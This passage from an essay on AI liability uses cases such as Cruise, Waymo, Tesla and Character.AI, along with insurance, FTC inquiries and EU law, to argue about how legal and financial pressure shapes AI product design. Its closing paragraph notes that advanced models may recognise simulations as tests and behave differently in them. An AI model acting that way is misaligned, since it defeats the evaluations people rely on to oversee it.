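Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Two federal penalties for incomplete or false reports about the crash came to $2 million. Both sums were small for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion, so the loss of permits and trust did far more damage. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. It moved the work into driver assistance, in which a person stays responsible for the car. The accident therefore helped to reverse one company's move from tool to agent.

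The industry as a whole kept the driverless design. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, provided about 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023 and more than 400,000 by early 2026. Waymo's own comparison, which covers 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Those miles are too few to show whether the cars also reduce deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so only about 1.5 would be expected over that distance.

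Waymo's record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a company must control its system well to sell it. But Waymo's failures are unusually easy to detect. A crash on a public street has witnesses, the cars record video, and federal rules require companies to report crashes. Outsiders can collect evidence too. In Austin, cameras on school buses helped the school district document at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025.

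The law can take far longer to act when a human driver is supposed to supervise the car. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on killed a young woman in Florida after the driver looked away to pick up his phone. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. A driverless-taxi company would have had no driver to share the blame. Liability law can therefore give sellers a reason to keep a person nominally in charge, even when that person is poorly placed to prevent an accident.

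### A chatbot company and the families who sued it

Character.AI sold conversations with invented characters. Its chatbots were closer to tools than agents because they took no action outside the chat window, yet families blamed them for the deaths of children. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida took his own life after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. His mother sued in October 2024, and other families also sued later. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed and treated the app as a product for some claims, so the company had to defend the app's design as well as its own conduct.

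Character.AI changed the design in November 2025, when it stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This came 21 months after the boy's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company by then, so the change cannot be credited to the lawsuits alone. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms.

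Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company said a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Anyone with an unsettled claim has to share that money with other creditors, unless insurance or another defendant can pay. Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal that brought back the founders, and much of that went to shareholders. A company's owners can therefore take out most of its value before the claims arrive.

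Character.AI is poor evidence that the market punishes dangerous products. Companion chatbots are expensive to run and hard to make money from, so the company might have failed even if no one had sued it. The service is also due to continue under its new owner, without the accounts of users under 18.

### What regulators, insurers and courts can do about AI

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. A year later it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had asked for documents about incidents and safeguards. The FTC usually cannot fine a company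 for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can require changes to a product. It has not yet required any in either inquiry, and so far the companies' main costs have been lawyers and staff time.

Many insurers have reacted to AI as their predecessors did to steamboat boilers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, partly because one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If the billing agent described earlier corrupted a client's records, a company with such an exclusion in its policy would have to pay for the damage itself. That might make buyers more careful, but it could also leave victims with claims against a company that cannot pay. It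 also removes the insurer, the one party that would have had a financial reason to inspect the agent.

Some insurers are trying the other approach. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a safety standard for agents with audits and insurance. It is hard to know what to inspect, because an AI developer may replace its model within months. Boiler insurers covered thousands of similar machines that failed in familiar ways. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the size, frequency and predictability of losses among the factors that determine how much insurers do to prevent them. For the most advanced AI, it favours a narrow, deep and restrictive insurance requirement over a broad, shallow and permissive one.

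The European Union is making it easier for injured people to claim compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The maker cannot use its terms of sale to escape liability. The first cases will take years, so any early effect on design will come from companies trying to avoid being sued.

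The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or companies' business losses. If an agent's nightly price checks stopped small hotels from taking bookings, as in the earlier example, the hotels would have to rely on other laws. A parent whose child suffered psychological harm from a chatbot would have a stronger claim under the directive.

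### When payment comes too late or not at all

All of these methods depend on harm turning into a cost for someone who can change the design. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δ. The accident would cause D dollars of harm, and the company could pay at most W. If q is the chance that victims prove their case, t the number of years before they are paid, and i the interest rate, then the precaution is worth

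Δ × q × min(D, W) / (1 + i)^t

to the company each year, where min(D, W) is the smaller of the two sums. It is worth Δ × D to everyone together.

Suppose, using invented figures, that D is $1 billion, W is $100 million, q is 50%, t is five years, i is 10% and Δ is one percentage point. The precaution is then worth $10 million a year to society but only about $310,000 to the company, so the company would not pay $1 million for it. A company with liability insurance has even less to gain, unless the insurer checks for the precaution and lowers the premium.

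When nobody notices a harm, q is close to zero. Everyone in Cincinnati knew that the *Moselle* had exploded, but a person whose data an agent exposed may never learn where the leak came from. Harm spread thinly across many people has a similar effect. If an agent wrongly charges a million people $5 each, the total is $5 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. Class actions and regulators can combine small claims, but only after someone notices the pattern.

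Harm that appears slowly increases t, and the people who chose the design may have left by the time anyone pays. Under the EU directive, the right to claim usually ends ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The formula may understate the problem, because a start-up that expects to run out of money within two years has little reason to worry about a court judgment in five years.

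Once a harm exceeds what a company can pay, a larger harm gives the company no more incentive to prevent it. Steamboat owners and Character.AI both reached the limit of what they could pay with accidents that killed far fewer people than a serious catastrophe would. Governments can require companies to hold more money or insurance, but no insurer could cover the worst outcomes that AI developers warn about.

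Irreversible harm also removes the chance to learn. Steamboat builders improved their boilers after hundreds of explosions, each of which left survivors and wreckage to study, and Cruise could send its cars new software. But Moonshot cannot recall an open-weight model after criminals have copied it, and if people permanently lost control of an AI system, they could not fix the design in a later version. Fitch thought it impossible to predict when a boiler catastrophe would happen or what it would cost, and concluded that the wisest course was the best possible inspection.

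Inspectors can catch a danger before it causes an accident, but only if they know what to look for. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to study why boilers failed, and blew some up in a quarry. It disproved several popular theories and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this kind of research may have done more for safety than the laws did. But the findings were slow to affect practice on the rivers. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and Congress didn't adopt many of its recommendations until 1852.

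AISI similarly replayed the July 2026 attacks in simulation to study failures where they could do no harm. But the Franklin Institute could assume that a boiler in a quarry would burst for the same reasons as one on a boat. AI testers can be less sure that their results will match real use, because the newest models often treat a simulation as a possible test and may behave differently in it.
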